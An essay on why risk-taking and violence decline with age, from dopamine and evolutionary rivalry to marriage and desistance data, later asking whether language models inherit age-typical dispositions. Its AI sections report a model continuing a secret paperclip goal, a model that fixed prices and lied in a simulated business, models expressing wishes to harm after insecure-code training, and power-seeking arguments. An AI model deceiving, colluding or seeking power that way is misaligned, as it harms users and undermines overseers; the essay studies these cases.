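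Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are mostly older, show that dopamine can still influence risk-taking late in life. *Subjective feelings associated with expectations and rewards during risky decision-making* describes how some of them suddenly start to gamble or shop excessively when they take drugs that act on dopamine. However, the disease damages the dopamine system far more than normal ageing does, so these patients can't show how the gradual loss of dopamine in healthy people affects risk-taking.

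In *Age-Related Changes in Risky Decision Making and Associated Neural Circuitry*, old rats were less willing than young ones to risk an electric shock. Rats have no finances to protect, so this suggests that ageing can produce caution without any change in social role. But the rats' caution was unrelated to the strength of the connections between the relevant brain regions. It also concerned punishment, which had little to do with the age difference in the phone game.

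The most direct test would be to give L-DOPA or a placebo to healthy people in their sixties and seventies and have them play the phone game. If lost dopamine causes their caution, the drug should make them gamble more often in gain trials, as younger players do, and leave their choices in other trials unchanged. Rutledge and colleagues note that dopamine drugs have already made older adults' brain activity and performance more youthful in memory tests. Measuring dopamine receptors in the same volunteers would strengthen the test, because those who had lost the most receptors should be the most cautious before taking the drug.

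## Competing explanations of the decline

Offending drops steeply after the late teens, before men have lost much testosterone or dopamine, so something else must cause a large part of the decline. Risky rivalry may benefit a man most before he has a partner and children. Marriage and work may restrain him, having fewer years ahead may change what he wants, or he may become weaker, more experienced and better off. These explanations overlap but lead to different predictions. A man who is still single and jobless at 40 should be almost as combative as he was at 25 if marriage and work matter most, but should have mellowed as much as his married friends if the number of years ahead matters most.

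### Rivalry before marriage and children

Wilson and Daly (1985) gave the best-known version of the evolutionary explanation in *Competitiveness, risk taking, and violence*, where they called young men's recklessness the "young male syndrome". They start from sexual selection, the part of natural selection that comes from competition for mates. A man can father many more children than a woman can bear, but if some men father a great many, others have none. Men who took risks to avoid having none may have left more descendants than men who didn't. Wilson and Daly therefore expect dangerous contests mainly among people of the age and sex that faced the fiercest reproductive competition in the past, and among people whose present circumstances suggest they won't reproduce.

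An invented example shows why a family should make a difference. Suppose a man can expect *A* more children if he avoids a fight and *G* if he fights and wins, while losing means death. If he wins with probability *p*, fighting leaves him more children on average when

$$pG > A, \qquad\text{that is, when } p > \frac{A}{G}$$

Suppose a man can expect three more children if he wins a fight (*G* = 3) and none if he loses. A bachelor with poor prospects, who can expect only 0.5 children if he doesn't fight, gains from fighting if his chance of winning is above 17%. A securely married man who can expect 2.4 more children without fighting needs a chance above 80%. Neither man has to think about descendants, because selection could have favoured a quick temper in men in the bachelor's position.

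If the decline follows an evolved timetable, the age pattern should appear in very different societies. *Killing the competition* (Daly and Wilson, 1990) reports that killers' ages followed a similar pattern in Canada, Detroit, Chicago, and England and Wales, although rates of killing unrelated people of the same sex ranged from 3.7 to 216.3 per million a year across the four samples. An evolved timetable would produce this similarity, but so would ordinary social life, if boys in all four places leave school, find work and marry at similar ages. The later peaks in Taiwan and South Korea suggest that any timetable is flexible.

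The explanation also predicts that men of the same age will behave differently if their prospects differ. Wilson and Daly found that in Detroit in 1972, teenagers with and without jobs were about equally likely to kill, but at every later age unemployed men killed much more often than employed men. A teenager without a job is in the same position as most of his friends, whereas a man of 35 without one has fallen behind his rivals.

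### Short lives in Chicago

If young men take more risks when they have little to look forward to, killings should be most common where people die young. Wilson and Daly later tested this by comparing neighbourhoods in *Life expectancy, economic inequality, homicide, and reproductive timing in Chicago neighbourhoods* (1997). Homicide rates for 1988 to 1993 varied more than 100-fold between neighbourhoods. Because murders themselves lower life expectancy, a simple comparison would be partly circular, so Wilson and Daly calculated life expectancy with the effect of homicide removed. By that measure, male life expectancy still ranged from 54 to 77 years and correlated strongly with the homicide rate. Adding economic inequality improved the prediction of homicide rates, but adding median household income did not.

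A boy who knows few old men may well conclude that patience isn't worthwhile, but the study measured neighbourhoods, not boys' expectations. Violence and early death could have a common cause, such as heavy drinking. Healthy families may also move away from violent streets. Leaving murders out of the mortality figures doesn't rule out either possibility.

Inequality is also associated with less extreme forms of violence. *Economic Inequality, Life Expectancy, and Interpersonal Violence in London Neighborhoods* (McLaughlin and Pound, 2024) compared 533 London wards using ambulance records of assaults and police records of violent crime. Both showed more violence in wards with larger economic differences between their neighbourhoods. The ambulance records are valuable because they don't depend on victims reporting a crime.

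These studies help to explain why a man of 20 is more dangerous in one district than in another, but they don't show why men in both districts calm down as they get older. The finding that willingness to take risks declines less with age in countries with more hardship comes closer to explaining this, because it concerns how fast willingness declines rather than how high it is at a given age.

### From species to individual people

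Psychologists often express the argument about short lives in terms of *life history theory*, which studies how organisms divide limited time and energy between growth, survival and reproduction. They place people on a "fast–slow continuum", where those at the fast end mature early, have children early and take risks. *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology* reports that all 20 recent psychology papers in a sample used this idea, but only 2 of 20 papers on other species did. Psychologists also include religiosity, optimism and attitudes to risk among the traits that supposedly occur together.

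*The evolution of life-history theory* explains that researchers noticed the continuum by comparing species, not by deriving it from formal evolutionary models. Mice breed early and die young, while elephants breed late and live long. But people who breed early may not resemble mice in other ways, because a pattern between groups can disappear or reverse within them. For example, larger houses go with better cars across families because rich families have both, but any one family that spends more on its house has less left for a car.

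*A Double-Track Pathway to Fast Strategy in Humans and Its Personality Correlates* looked for the continuum in 1,043 outpatients, whose personalities ranged from healthy to severely disordered. If people trade reproduction against everything else, those who put more effort into reproducing should put less into status, wealth and staying alive. The study found neither this pattern nor a clear trade-off between having children now and having them later. Outpatients may be unusual, but a theory about individuals has to pass tests like this before anyone can use it to explain why a particular man is reckless.

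Wilson and Daly's argument does not depend on the continuum, only on the premise that rivalry benefited men more when they had not yet found a partner. It leaves open whether men follow an inherited timetable or respond to their situation. If they respond to their situation, evolution may explain why marriage and work calm them, in which case the evolutionary and social explanations describe the same events.

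### Marriage, work and the calmer men who marry

The leading social explanation is Sampson and Laub's theory of *age-graded informal social control*, set out in *Understanding Desistance from Crime* (Laub and Sampson, 2001). People are more likely to offend when their ties to others are weak, and the ties that matter change with age. Parents and teachers watch a boy of twelve. By nineteen he may have left home and school but not yet have a wife or an employer who would object if he were arrested. The theory assumes that crime stays about as tempting as people age, while marriage and work give them more to lose by offending.

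The theory therefore predicts that events change a man's behaviour at whatever age they happen. A man who marries at 22 should calm down earlier than one who marries at 35, and should become more dangerous again if the marriage ends. Men have some say in these events. Laub and Sampson interviewed some of the Massachusetts reform-school boys as old men. *Testing a rational choice model of "desistance"* (Thomas and Vogel, 2019) quotes their observation that choice was the most striking theme in the men's accounts of why they stopped offending.

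Homicide records fit part of the prediction. In Detroit, single and married men killed unrelated men at similar rates when very young, but single men had much higher rates after 25. But marriage can't explain the whole decline, because the rate also fell with age among unmarried men.

It is also unclear how much of the difference marriage causes, since calmer men may be more likely to marry. Imagine 50 calm men who each commit one offence a year and 50 wild men who each commit five. If 40 of the calm men marry but only 10 of the wild ones do, the averages are

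$$\text{married: } \frac{40\times1+10\times5}{50}=1.8 \qquad \text{unmarried: } \frac{10\times1+40\times5}{50}=4.2$$

Married men commit 57% fewer offences in this example, although marriage has changed nobody.

Researchers can avoid this error by comparing the same man's married and unmarried years, which removes permanent differences between men. But a man might find someone willing to marry him only after he stops drinking and starts getting up in the morning. His offending would then be lower in his married years even if marriage had no effect on it. To distinguish this from an effect of marriage, researchers have to check whether offending falls before or after the wedding.

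In Canadian records from 1974 to 1983, divorced and widowed men killed about as often as single men and much more often than married men of the same age. Divorced men may have been violent before the divorce, which may be why their wives left. That explanation is less likely for widowers, so their higher rate suggests that marriage itself restrains men, but the estimates for widowers are imprecise because few of them are young.

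If adult roles such as marriage cause the decline, marrying later should delay it. Americans now marry much later than they did in 1980, yet people in their early twenties offend less than people that age used to. Marriage may restrain those who marry, but something else must have lowered crime among the young.

### Fewer years ahead

The psychologist Laura Carstensen's *socioemotional selectivity theory* concerns what people want. People with a long future seek information and contacts that may be useful later. According to *Social network shrinking is explained by active and passive effects*, which summarises the theory, people care more about emotionally satisfying relationships as their future shortens, and drop less valued ones. The same reasoning applies to rank. Suppose a promotion takes so much effort to win that someone must hold it for five years to make the effort worthwhile. It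 is worth pursuing at 40, with 25 years of work left, but not at 62, with three.

The distinctive prediction is that the time people expect to have left matters more than their age. Carstensen and her colleagues tested this by asking people to imagine different futures. Young people who imagined that they were about to move far away became more likely to choose to spend time with someone close to them, as older people usually do. Older people's preference for familiar company weakened when they imagined a medical advance that would greatly lengthen their lives. These experiments only tested choices of company, though, and people who prefer familiar company may still want to beat a rival.

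The theory explains early desistance poorly. A man who expects to live to 80 has 60 years left at 20 and 45 at 35. His remaining years fall by a quarter, while offending can halve over the same period. The theory is more plausible for later life. Dohmen and colleagues adjusted for how often people thought about the future, and the age pattern barely changed. This is only a rough check of the theory, because a person can think about the future often and still expect it to be short.

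Carstensen also seems to disagree with Wilson and Daly about how a short future affects people. Wilson and Daly found more deadly rivalry in Chicago where lives were shorter, whereas Carstensen's theory implies that people with little time left will strive less. Both could be right if a short future makes people hurry to get what they don't yet have, but makes those who already have it less eager for more. A childless man of 25 with a fatal illness and a grandfather of 80 might then behave quite differently, even if both expected to live five more years.

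### Ageing monkeys and chimpanzees

Monkeys probably don't know even roughly how many years they have left. If they also become choosier about company as they age, the change doesn't require an awareness of approaching death. *Within-individual changes reveal increasing social selectivity with age in rhesus macaques* followed the same females over time and found that they became more selective.

*Social network shrinking*, a study of another group of wild macaques, found that older animals had smaller networks but were not more selective. Frailty or falling motivation could produce this pattern, since a tired animal might reduce contact with all its companions equally. However, *The ecology of ageing in wild societies* describes growing evidence of selectivity in older animals of several species, including red deer, killer whales and the chimpanzees that Rosati and colleagues studied in 2020.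 The chimpanzee result is especially relevant because chimpanzees are among our closest relatives and the males compete hard for rank.

These findings weaken the claim that people must sense their time running out before they become selective. They don't refute it, because people and chimpanzees could become selective for different reasons.

In many primate species, a male keeps the top rank only while he and his allies can defeat rivals, often for just a few years in his prime. After losing that rank, he may avoid the new leader only because he would be injured in a fight, and might challenge him again if he could win. A man of 70 can own a company or command an army without being able to beat anyone in a fight, so monkeys are a better guide to physical fights between people than to competition for office.

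### Strength, experience and something to lose

Physical weakness can't explain why human violence falls so early. According to *Age and Crime*, physical decline is very gradual until the early fifties, but robbery and burglary, which require some strength and agility, fall rapidly from a peak in mid-adolescence. Frailty becomes a better explanation after 60, when a fight is harder to win and a broken hip can be fatal.

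Experience may matter more in driving. Wilson and Daly found that in 1970, American male drivers had a higher death rate than female drivers for the same distance driven, and the gap was widest in the late teens and early twenties. Women of that age are also new to driving, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the gap. But young male drivers tend to underestimate danger and overestimate their skill, compared with women and older men. Some of them may therefore slow down later because they judge danger and their own skill more accurately, even if they enjoy risk as much as before.

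People may also stop because they have more to lose. Thomas and Vogel tested this with 585 participants in Pathways to Desistance, a study of serious juvenile offenders in Phoenix and Philadelphia. They compared the same people's answers at two ages:

| | Ages 16–17 | Ages 23–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of crime committed in a year | 2.11 | 0.69 |
| Thrill expected from crime (0–10) | 2.59 | 1.51 |
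| Respect or fear expected from peers (0–4) | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Expected chance of arrest (0–10) | 5.23 | 5.99 |
| Expected social cost of arrest (0–4) | 1.76 | 2.40 |

As adults, they expected less pleasure and less standing from crime, and more trouble. They might also have cared more or less about each of these things. To separate the two kinds of change, let the amount of crime at each age be *a* + *bx*, where *x* is an expectation and *b* is the weight people give it. In simplified form, the fall between the two ages is

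$$\bar y_1-\bar y_2 = b_1(\bar x_1-\bar x_2) + (b_1-b_2)\,\bar x_2 + (a_1-a_2)$$

The first term, the part due to changed expectations, accounted for 46% of the fall, or 51% when Thomas and Vogel also allowed for impulsivity and time in custody. Most of it came from expecting less thrill and less respect from peers. Expecting a higher chance of arrest accounted for about 5%, and expecting worse social consequences accounted for almost nothing.

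That seems to contradict the idea that people stop offending because they have more to lose, but the relationship between expected social cost and offending also changed with age. It was undetectable at 16 and 17, while at 23 and 24 each extra point on the cost scale was associated with about 18% fewer kinds of crime. People may therefore have to care about what they could lose before it restrains them.

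The link between expected peer respect and offending changed even more. Each extra point went with about 77% more kinds of crime in the teens, but only 10% more in the twenties, an increase indistinguishable from zero. The questions included whether robbing somebody would make others afraid to bother the robber, so this is unusually direct evidence about dominance. By their early twenties, these people saw less to gain from intimidation, and those who still expected to gain from it were hardly more likely to offend. The analysis can't prove that the change in attitude came first, because someone who gives up burglary for other reasons may later come to see it as less fun.

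### Forty measures at once

Hirschi and Gottfredson claimed that no social or psychological variable known to criminologists could account for the decline. Gary Sweeten, Alex Piquero and Laurence Steinberg challenged this in 2013 with data on more than 1,300 people from the Pathways study, whom researchers had followed for seven years from an average age of 16. As ASU News' *Age and the decline in crime* describes, they allowed for 40 things that changed over those years and calculated how much of the fall in crime between 15 and 25 remained. The share accounted for is

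$$1-\frac{\text{fall in crime with the other measures held constant}}{\text{fall in crime without them}}$$

| Group of measures | Examples | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Social learning | Antisocial friends, peer pressure, gangs | 49% |
| Strain | Homelessness, being a victim, seeing others victimised | 40% |
| Social control | Relationships, children, school, probation | 26% |
| Psychosocial maturity | Impulse control, self-regulation | 24% |
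| All 40 measures together | | 69% |

The four groups' shares add up to 139% because they overlap. A young man who leaves a gang loses his antisocial friends and is less likely to be attacked, so the same event counts towards both social learning and strain. Only 16 of the 40 measures made a statistically significant difference.

This is strong evidence against the claim that the decline can't be explained, but the factors that account for it didn't necessarily cause it. Someone who stops offending for any reason will probably see less of his criminal friends and witness fewer assaults, which would make some of these measures consequences of desistance.

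The remaining 31% is equally hard to interpret. ASU News quotes Sweeten as being surprised that age still had a direct effect, but measurement error alone could make it appear to have one. If a single influence caused the whole decline, but 30% of the variation in its questionnaire scores among people of the same age was random error, holding those scores constant would remove only 70% of the decline, and age would seem to cause the rest. Physical ageing may cause part of the 31%, but the figure doesn't measure how much.

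### Which explanations need an ageing body

Young and old bodies differ, but so do the lives of their owners. The explanations can be sorted by asking what would have to change for a man of 25 to behave like a much older one:

| Explanation | What would have to change | Does it need an ageing body? |
|---|---|---|
| Frailty | His strength and how quickly he heals | Yes |
| Evolved timetable | The maturity of his brain and hormones | Yes |
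| Evolved response to prospects | His chances of finding a partner and a secure income | No |
| Social control | His marriage, job and friends | No |
| Time horizon | How long he expects to live | No |
| Experience | What he has learned from earlier risks | No |
| More to lose | His possessions and reputation, and how much he values them | No |

Explanations that don't require an ageing body can still depend on one in practice. Most people who expect a short future do so because they are old, and reputations take years to build. But each of these changes can also come early or late. A man can become a widower at 30 or a first-time father at 55, and the explanations based on roles predict that his behaviour will change when the event happens, whatever his age.

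Not all of the 69% of the decline that Sweeten and colleagues accounted for can be attributed to beliefs, roles and circumstances. The parts explained by antisocial friends and homelessness can, but impulse control may improve because the brain matures, because a young man has a job where he is punished for lateness, or because he has decided to change. A questionnaire would show the same improvement in each case.

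## What a model trained on text by people of all ages could learn

A language model has no ageing body, no marriage and no shrinking number of years left to live, so the causes that make people less combative with age can't affect it directly. It could still imitate the behaviour of people they have affected. This possibility is relevant to an older argument about whether machines would seek dominance at all.

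### Whether a machine would seek dominance

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear domineering machines are mistaken about where the drive to dominate comes from. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as saying that such fears project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, despots exist because natural selection shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him arguing that intelligence is a means of reaching goals but doesn't supply them.

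The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They write that we tend to confuse intelligence with the desire for rank because intelligence helped our ancestors win rank. In their view, AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed an instinct to survive or dominate. Zador and LeCun point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. They conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence.

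The elephants are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the males also have more to gain from a fight. In people, testosterone has shown only a weak link with aggression and no clear effect on willingness to compete. But the main argument doesn't depend on testosterone, because chatbots haven't been bred through fights over mates, whatever produced the drive in our ancestors.

The usual reply is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek it without an instinct to dominate. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complain that Pinker overlooks this argument. A system that sought power for this reason would not behave like a person of any particular age.

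A model might also copy the drive for dominance from people. Natural selection would have shaped that drive in the people who wrote its training text, and the model would learn some of it from their writing. Novels, forums and court reports are full of threats and plots, and a model can predict them better if it captures what a man who wants to be feared is likely to do next.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a case of copying from fiction. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, began the private reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with a goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded a wish for paperclips, so the stories are the probable source. However, the researchers' opening words had already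 given the character a secret goal, so the case shows that a model can imitate a fictional villain when prompted, but not that it would seek power unprompted.

Copying can be hard to distinguish from instrumental convergence. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Both tactics are profitable and also appear in human accounts of ruthless business people.

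### A fixed disposition, a mixture or neither

If models do copy people's attitudes to rank and risk, the age of those people matters. A model could acquire a *fixed age-typical disposition* and behave like, for example, a 20-year-old in every conversation. It could acquire an *age mixture*, a weighted set of dispositions typical of different ages, where the conversation affects which one appears. Or it could have no age-typical disposition, because something else determines its choices.

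The mixture has a simple mathematical form. Let *x* be a response, such as accepting a gamble, and let *p*(*x* | *a*) be the probability that an author of age *a* would give it. If *w*(*a*) is the weight of that age, the probability that the model gives the response is

$$P(x)=\sum_a w(a)\,p(x\mid a)$$

A context *c*, meaning the text the model has received so far, changes the weights. Ages at which people are more likely to write such text gain weight:

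$$w(a\mid c)\;\propto\; w(a)\,p(c\mid a)$$

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes an established view with the same structure, in which a base model's predictions average over many possible characters, some much more probable than others.

Suppose the authors are aged 20, 45 or 70, and the context mentions a hip operation and grandchildren:

| Author's age | Starting weight | Accepts the gamble | Relative likelihood of the context | New weight |
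|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 60% | 1 | 0.24 |
| 45 | 0.4 | 45% | 2 | 0.38 |
| 70 | 0.1 | 30% | 8 | 0.38 |

The context lowers the model's rate of gambling from 0.5 × 60 + 0.4 × 45 + 0.1 × 30 = 51% to 43%, although nobody has mentioned risk.

An average can't show that a model contains a mixture of dispositions from authors of different ages. If willingness to gamble falls in a straight line between ages 20 and 45, we'd also expect 51% from a 35-year-old author, so a model with a fixed disposition typical of that age would have the same average.

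A model with an age mixture and a model with a fixed disposition differ in how their behaviour varies between conversations. Suppose 40% of 20-year-olds, 10% of 45-year-olds and no 70-year-olds use a certain slang word, and that people of the same age gamble equally often whether or not they use it. With the starting weights, the model with an age mixture would gamble in 57.5% of the conversations in which it used the word and in 49% of the others. The model with a fixed disposition would gamble equally often in both. Researchers would need over 500 conversations of each kind to detect the 8.5-point difference reliably.

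A model with no age-typical disposition might follow expected value, choosing whichever option pays more on average. It would always take an even chance of 12 euros over a sure 5, but never over a sure 7. Signs of age in the conversation wouldn't change its choices. It might still play a cautious pensioner convincingly on request, so its skill at role-play isn't evidence of what guides its default choices.

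*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view that post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. A model built this way could combine a 60-year-old's formal prose with a 20-year-old's taste for gambling. The mixture formula assumes that each age's traits occur together. If a model can combine traits from different ages, one sign of age could become stronger without the others doing so.

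### Whose writing a model learns from

The true weights are hard to establish, because most web pages don't state the writer's age. They also won't match the ages of the population. The share of text from each age depends on how many people of that age there are, how much each writes and how much of their writing developers keep:

$$w(a)\;\propto\; \text{people}(a)\times\text{text per person}(a)\times\text{share kept}(a)$$

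Suppose a hypothetical population has equal numbers of 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds, and the younger group writes five times as much. If the developers' quality filters keep half of the younger group's text and nine tenths of the older group's, the young supply 2.8 times as much of the training text as the old. If developers repeat some sources during training, such as books, the ratio changes again.

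People who write a lot may also be unusual for their age. For example, young men who often get into fights may publish less writing than those who never do. A model would then learn the habits of 20-year-olds who write, and they may be much less violent than the arrest figures suggest. But people are also more likely to write about a fight than about an uneventful evening, which biases the text in the other direction.

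Text also resembles questionnaires more than laboratory tasks, because much of it is people describing themselves. Older people say they are clearly less willing to take risks than younger people say they are, but on average the two groups' choices in risk tasks hardly differ. A model that learned from self-descriptions could show the larger difference even in a lottery task. Asked to act as a 70-year-old, it might turn down gambles that many real 70-year-olds accept.

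### Writing by the old and writing about them

Training text teaches a model how people of each age write and also how people of other ages portray them, stereotypes included. For example, a man of 70 may recall in a memoir the fights he had at 20, a woman of 30 may write a novel with a timid grandfather in it, and adults write most news reports about teenage crime.

The mixture formula concerns authors, but a prompt such as "answer as a 70-year-old" may draw largely on portrayals. Suppose 70-year-old authors accept a gamble 30% of the time, while old characters in other people's stories accept it 10% of the time. If the model's version of a 70-year-old comes three quarters from stories and one quarter from older people's own writing, it accepts

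$$0.75\times 10\%+0.25\times 30\% = 15\%$$

of the gambles. With 20-year-olds still at 60%, the gap between the ages grows from 30 percentage points to 45. A researcher who only stated an age in the prompt might take this exaggeration for knowledge of real ageing. Giving the model a few paragraphs by a real 70-year-old, without stating the writer's age, would rely less on portrayals, provided the model could recognise the writer as old.

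Text generated by a model poses the same problem. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used a language model to write conversations with users of known age. The prompts specified one of four age groups and required the topic or manner of speaking to reflect the user's age. A program that learned to recognise age from these conversations could be recognising a model's portrayal of how old people talk. One group also covers everyone from 18 to 64, so the labels can't distinguish men at the usual peak age for violence from middle-aged men.

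### How well models guess a writer's age

An age mixture can respond to unstated age only if the model detects signs of that age in the text. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested this in six models by asking them whether a 17-year-old boy's answer was written by him, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. Claude Fable 5 was right in 33 of 36 trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20 of 40. DeepSeek V4 was right in 4 of 42, fewer than the 14 or so expected from random guessing, and chose the woman in 25.

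Models that do much worse than chance must be relying on misleading cues. In this test, they tended to read formal, hedged phrasing as a sign of an older writer. However, the counts all come from one answer by one teenager, so they show how consistently each model judged that text, not how well it recognises teenagers in general. The three labels also differed in sex, which may have affected the guesses.

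The mixture of ages a model imitates depends more on the model's own associations than on the writer's true age. If a model associates formal prose with older people, a formally written question from a teenager could shift the mixture towards older people's dispositions. Assistants usually write formally and with many qualifications, and their earlier answers are part of the context, so their own style might push them towards older people's choices. This is speculative, because a model's explicit guess about a writer's age may not match how it uses the same cues when predicting text.

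The user's age also need not match the age of the persona that answers. A 20-year-old may ask a question on a forum and get a reply from a 50-year-old. A model could recognise the 20-year-old's age perfectly and still correctly predict an older person's answer.

### Learning about ageing without growing older

Much of the text on the web comes from the past few decades, so a model's training data mostly contains people of different ages writing at roughly the same time. A model asked to play a 70-year-old may draw mainly on text by people born in the 1940s and 1950s. The 70-year-old it plays could differ from the 20-year-old it plays because people become more cautious as they age, or because the two grew up in different times. Cross-sectional surveys have the same weakness.

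Some text follows people through time. A novelist's letters may cover fifty years, and many people write that they were wild until their first child was born. From such text a model can learn what usually happens as people grow older. Given the first chapter of a memoir about street fights, it could write a plausible last chapter in which the narrator has settled down and spends his time gardening.

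The character is older in that last chapter, but writing it doesn't change the model. Developers normally shuffle pretraining documents, so a model doesn't train on young people's writing first and old people's later. Halfway through pretraining, it predicts everyone's text less well than it will at the end, but that doesn't make it resemble an adolescent. Once training ends, its parameters stay fixed unless someone trains it again. Further training could equally make its answers more cautious or bolder. Training a newer model on more recent text is more like running a new survey than following one person as they age.

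A model can switch immediately between characters of different ages, for example when a user asks for a reckless recruit in one message and a retired judge in the next. A person cannot move back and forth between ages like this, so a model's age mixture describes the characters it can play and not a stage of life.

### How post-training could select a persona

Post-training narrows the range of characters that users normally meet. Marks and colleagues build on earlier proposals by Andreas (2022) and Shanahan and colleagues (2023) that language models produce text by simulating characters. In their account, the model learns a distribution over personas during pretraining. Each post-training example is then evidence about which persona the assistant is, so personas likely to give the approved answer become more probable and others less so.

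Applied to age, *n* examples with questions *qᵢ* and approved answers *yᵢ* would change the weights to

$$w_n(a)\;\propto\; w(a)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i\mid q_i,a)$$

Even a slight bias towards one age can have a large effect over many examples. Suppose a 45-year-old is 5% more likely to give each approved answer than someone of 20 or 70. After 100 examples, the 45-year-old's weight in the model's mixture of ages has grown by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, relative to the others. If it started at 0.4, it is now about 0.99. Mentioning a hip operation and grandchildren would then hardly change the model's choices. So a base model could contain a mixture of ages while the assistant made from it had a nearly fixed disposition, even if its developers never considered age.

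Real training probably doesn't update the weights so neatly, and Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version of this view too strong. But training a model on one trait of a period or group can lead it to adopt other traits too. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states. A similar experiment could train a model on the slang of 20-year-olds and check whether it also became readier to gamble or to threaten a rival.

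Some evidence suggests that post-training selects an adult, professional persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped characters by the patterns of activity inside models playing them. According to Marks and colleagues, the assistant lay close to helpful, professional human characters, and the same dimension already existed in the base models. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that most models gave more adult-like than child-like answers by default. Professionals are usually adults of working age, so these findings fit a middle-aged persona, but they can't distinguish a persona aged 30 from one aged 60.

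The selected persona is also an AI, and models have learned about fictional AIs as well as people. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills to preserve itself, but its behaviour isn't typical of any human age. Post-training could therefore remove age-typical behaviour without removing dominance.

The selection may not be permanent. In *The Assistant Axis*, the persona of the model Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant over the course of a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress. If the assistant has a typical age, the model might imitate people of other ages again during a long conversation.

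### Characters that resemble the assistant

*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers a way to test which people an assistant resembles. The researchers trained models on thousands of short stories about human characters, then checked which characters' habits the assistant picked up. In one experiment, helpful characters talked about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The researchers also swapped the habits, in case one was easier to learn.

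Another experiment varied only the university on the characters' mugs and sweatshirts. The assistant adopted the habits of characters from elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of characters from less prestigious ones 21.7% of the time. The researchers infer that the model represents the assistant as more similar to people from elite universities. Varying the characters' ages instead, using 25, 45 and 70, would test whether the assistant also resembles people of a particular age.

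When the researchers instructed a trained model to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive characters' habit. It had learned both habits, and the persona determined which one appeared. An assistant that normally behaves like a cautious professional could likewise retain a young man's readiness to fight and show it when a prompt calls for such a character.

The same study may count against persona selection as an account of the assistant. Its stories contained only humans, so they gave no direct evidence about how an AI assistant behaves, yet they changed the assistant. Resemblance alone seems to be enough for a habit to spread from the characters to the assistant. If so, stories about people could influence an assistant's attitude to risk even if its developers had trained it to present itself as an ageless machine.

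### Criticism of the persona account

Models trained to write insecure computer code sometimes express a wish to harm people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that someone who writes such code is more likely to be malicious. A commenter on the post objected that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers with poor training, so the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. A co-author replied that the code looked deliberately harmful, and that the relevant test is whether malice became more common than before training.

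Both points can be true. If 1% of programmers are malicious and they are ten times as likely as the others to write such code, seeing one example raises the probability that a programmer is malicious from 1% to about 9%, so an innocent explanation is still more likely. The critic is still right that predictions made in advance would be better evidence. For age, researchers would have to state before training which habits, once learned, should also lead the model to imitate youthful risk-taking.

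A different objection concerns training that relies less on imitation. Developers increasingly reward models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the persona account leaves out part of what drives current and future AI systems. In the comments, one participant argues that training on checkable problems strengthens new mechanisms and weakens those that predict human writing, because the best solutions look less and less like anything a person would write. Another replies that this training also strengthens human traits such as diligence, and that users still set the goals.

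Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could weaken their account, though they did not notice this in 2025, when developers expanded post-training considerably. If the critics are right, age-typical attitudes should fade first where they reduce the model's reward. A model trained on thousands of investment problems and scored on average profit would score lower if it copied a young man's love of long shots or an old man's fear of losses, so its choices should move towards maximising expected value. A model rewarded for the outcome of negotiations might learn to make threats, whatever the age of the people it once imitated, because threats sometimes work.

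## Tests of language models with and without a stated age

Researchers have given language models personality questionnaires, gambles and surveys of values. If the prompt doesn't state an age, the model's answers show whose choices they resemble by default, but if it does, they may show only what the model has learned about how people of that age are supposed to behave.

### Closest to the young, but sometimes close to nobody

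Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, compared six models' answers to the World Values Survey with people's answers. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and several small open ones, are long out of date, so the study now matters mainly for its method. The researchers asked the models 249 questions in 13 categories, such as religion, security, ethics and economics. They worded each question in eight ways and averaged the answers, because changing the wording changed the answers to 56% of the questions.

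For people, they averaged the answers of six age groups, from 18–24 to 65 and over, in each of 62 countries. They then condensed the answers in each category into three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and calculated how far the model (*M*) was from each age group (*i*):

$$d_i=\sqrt{(x_M-x_i)^2+(y_M-y_i)^2+(z_M-z_i)^2}$$

Finally, they ranked the age groups by distance from the model, nearest first, and fitted a straight line through the ranks. A slope of 1 means each older group is farther away than the one before it, and a slope of −1 means each is nearer.

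In the United States, the models were generally closer to younger people. In China, the models tested were also closer to younger people in most categories, but not on happiness and well-being. This pattern was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria. Across the six models and 13 categories, 46 of the 78 slopes differed from zero at the lenient 10% significance level, and not all of those 46 showed a model closer to younger people.

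The ranks don't show how close the model's answer is to any age group's average. Suppose people aged 18 to 24 average 6.0 on a ten-point question and each older group averages 0.2 less, down to 5.0 for the oldest. A model that answers 6 and a model that answers 10 both get a slope of 1, although the first matches the youngest group's average and the second is four points above it, which is four times the gap between the youngest and oldest groups.

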